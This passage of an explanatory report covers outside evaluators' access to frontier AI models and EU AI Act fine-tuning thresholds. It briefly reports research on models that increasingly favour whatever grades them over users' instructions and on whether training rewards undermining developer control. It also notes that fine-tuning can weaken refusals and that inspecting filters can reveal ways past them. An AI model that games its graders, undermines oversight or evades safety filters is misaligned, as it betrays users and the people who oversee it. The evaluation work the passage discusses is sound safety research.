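Anthropic was the first to start, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving METR this access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public.

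OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire a month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length:

- METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. It can prompt versions of the model saved during the run and design experiments to bring out bad behaviour that OpenAI's tests missed.
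- Apollo will send six people for four months to study, among other things, whether training rewards models for undermining their developer's control.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse the model's internals to help monitor and debug training. This comes closest to improving a model, but OpenAI's researchers will decide what to change.

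METR's experiments might include some fine-tuning, because evaluators sometimes fine-tune a model to find abilities it doesn't normally show. That fine-tuning would be a way of measuring the model, and OpenAI's customers would never use the fine-tuned version.

Several researchers think OpenAI has fallen short of its September promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators had very narrow scopes and no access to the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In October, METR had asked for outside experimenters to have the same access as an employee to code and infrastructure, including training code,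 as Mother Jones reported in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). That access would in principle let an outsider repeat a stage of training with a defence added.

Even access only for testing could let evaluators compare versions of a model saved during reinforcement learning and see whether a safety gain, such as one from an academic defence, fades and roughly when. In earlier work with OpenAI, Apollo found that models can increasingly put the preferences of whatever grades them above a user's instructions as this training continues. Outsiders with only the finished model could not have observed this change.

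Evaluators who also trained defences would have a conflict of interest, because they would later be judging their own work. Anthropic requires evaluators not to own equity in the company for much the same reason. Academics who want to train defences would do better with a separate visiting programme. Anthropic has already tried something similar by giving an outside safety researcher employee-level access for a research project.

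Such a programme would also need more time than most evaluators get. Charnock and colleagues point out that Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. A few days may be enough to find a jailbreak, but adapting a defence to an unfamiliar model and then thoroughly testing that defence against attacks could take months.

### When fine-tuning brings legal duties in Europe

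The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to document the model, set a copyright policy and summarise the training data, among other duties. Under the guidance in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a university that published a hardened copy of Kimi K2 would become the provider of a new model only in exceptional cases, when the modification used more than one-third of the original model's training compute.

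The threshold for Kimi K2, a third of its training compute, is about 10²⁴ FLOP. Fine-tuning the model on 50 million tokens takes about 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is 100,000 times less. A typical academic has four A100s, which would need more than 75 years to reach the threshold.

Developers don't always publish how much compute they used. If a modifier can't find out or estimate the figure, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. The Commission presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Academic fine-tuning uses far less than even the lower threshold, about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP. That much compute would take four A100s two and a half years and is more than the whole pretraining run of a *Deep Ignorance* model.

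The rule is somewhat uncertain in borderline cases because the guidelines aren't legally binding and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which the Commission will assess case by case, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Compute is a poor measure of the change in systemic risk, because even a tiny fine-tuning run can badly weaken a model's refusals.

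A modifier who crossed the threshold would normally have to document only the modification and its new data. For a model with systemic risk, however, the modifier takes on all the systemic-risk obligations, including notifying the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

The threshold doesn't discourage developers from adopting academic methods either. Fine-tuning by the original provider counts as part of the same model's life cycle, however much compute it uses, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

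### Proposals for wider access, and what they would cost

A public research commons would give universities shared computers, models and data, as NAIRR has begun to do in the United States. For robustness research, it could keep the base, intermediate and finished versions of a large open model ready to train, along with a common set of attacks. Small groups could then test defences on a model too large for their own machines. Governments would have to provide continuing funding for GPUs and permanent engineers, because a commons built around one model would soon fall behind the frontier.

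Structured access shifts some of the burden from the public to developers. The company keeps the weights and lets approved researchers use some internal tools through a controlled interface. Charnock and colleagues expect this to take time from staff who may have little to spare, and suggest shared standards and a dedicated contact person to reduce the work. They also consider hiding the weights cryptographically or in secure hardware, but these techniques are still too slow or awkward for routine use on large models. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models already calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, but it doesn't define the word. Access for testing alone would also not let an academic train a defence.

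Legal protection would be the cheapest of these measures. Companies' terms of service often forbid attempts to bypass safeguards, so a researcher who tests a jailbreak may lose their account or worry about being sued. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour, in which companies would promise not to sue or ban people doing good-faith safety research. But a researcher's prompts look the same as an attacker's, so someone would have to decide who qualifies. A safe harbour would help academics attack closed models and report the results, but it wouldn't let them fine-tune those models.

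### The security objections

The main objection to open weights is that nobody can take them back once they are released. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) adds that developers often can't enforce licences that forbid misuse. These problems are a strong argument against publishing the most dangerous models merely so that academics can study them. The argument is stronger still for base versions, which have no safety training for a misuser to remove. The paper proposes releasing weights in tiers, with more openness for models that developers have shown to be safe.

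Controlled access also carries risks, though smaller ones. Charnock and colleagues warn that someone who can fine-tune a model and inspect its filters may learn how to get past them, and could leak that knowledge or use it. A dishonest evaluator could ask a helpful-only model for help with a cyberattack. Even a model's next-token probabilities can reveal details of its size and design. Companies also worry that people who work with several labs will carry ideas from one to another.

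Companies can use many safeguards familiar from other industries, such as temporary accounts, activity logs, limiting each visitor to the information they need, and keeping the most sensitive work on site. In the talks over embedded evaluators, the companies also discussed having staff watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

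A study of defences could fit within these limits. The academics would bring the data and the training method, and the fine-tuned weights would stay on the company's servers. The academics would need the company's permission to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Information about how a company trains its models is the most valuable to its competitors and also the most useful to anyone trying to repeat the experiment.
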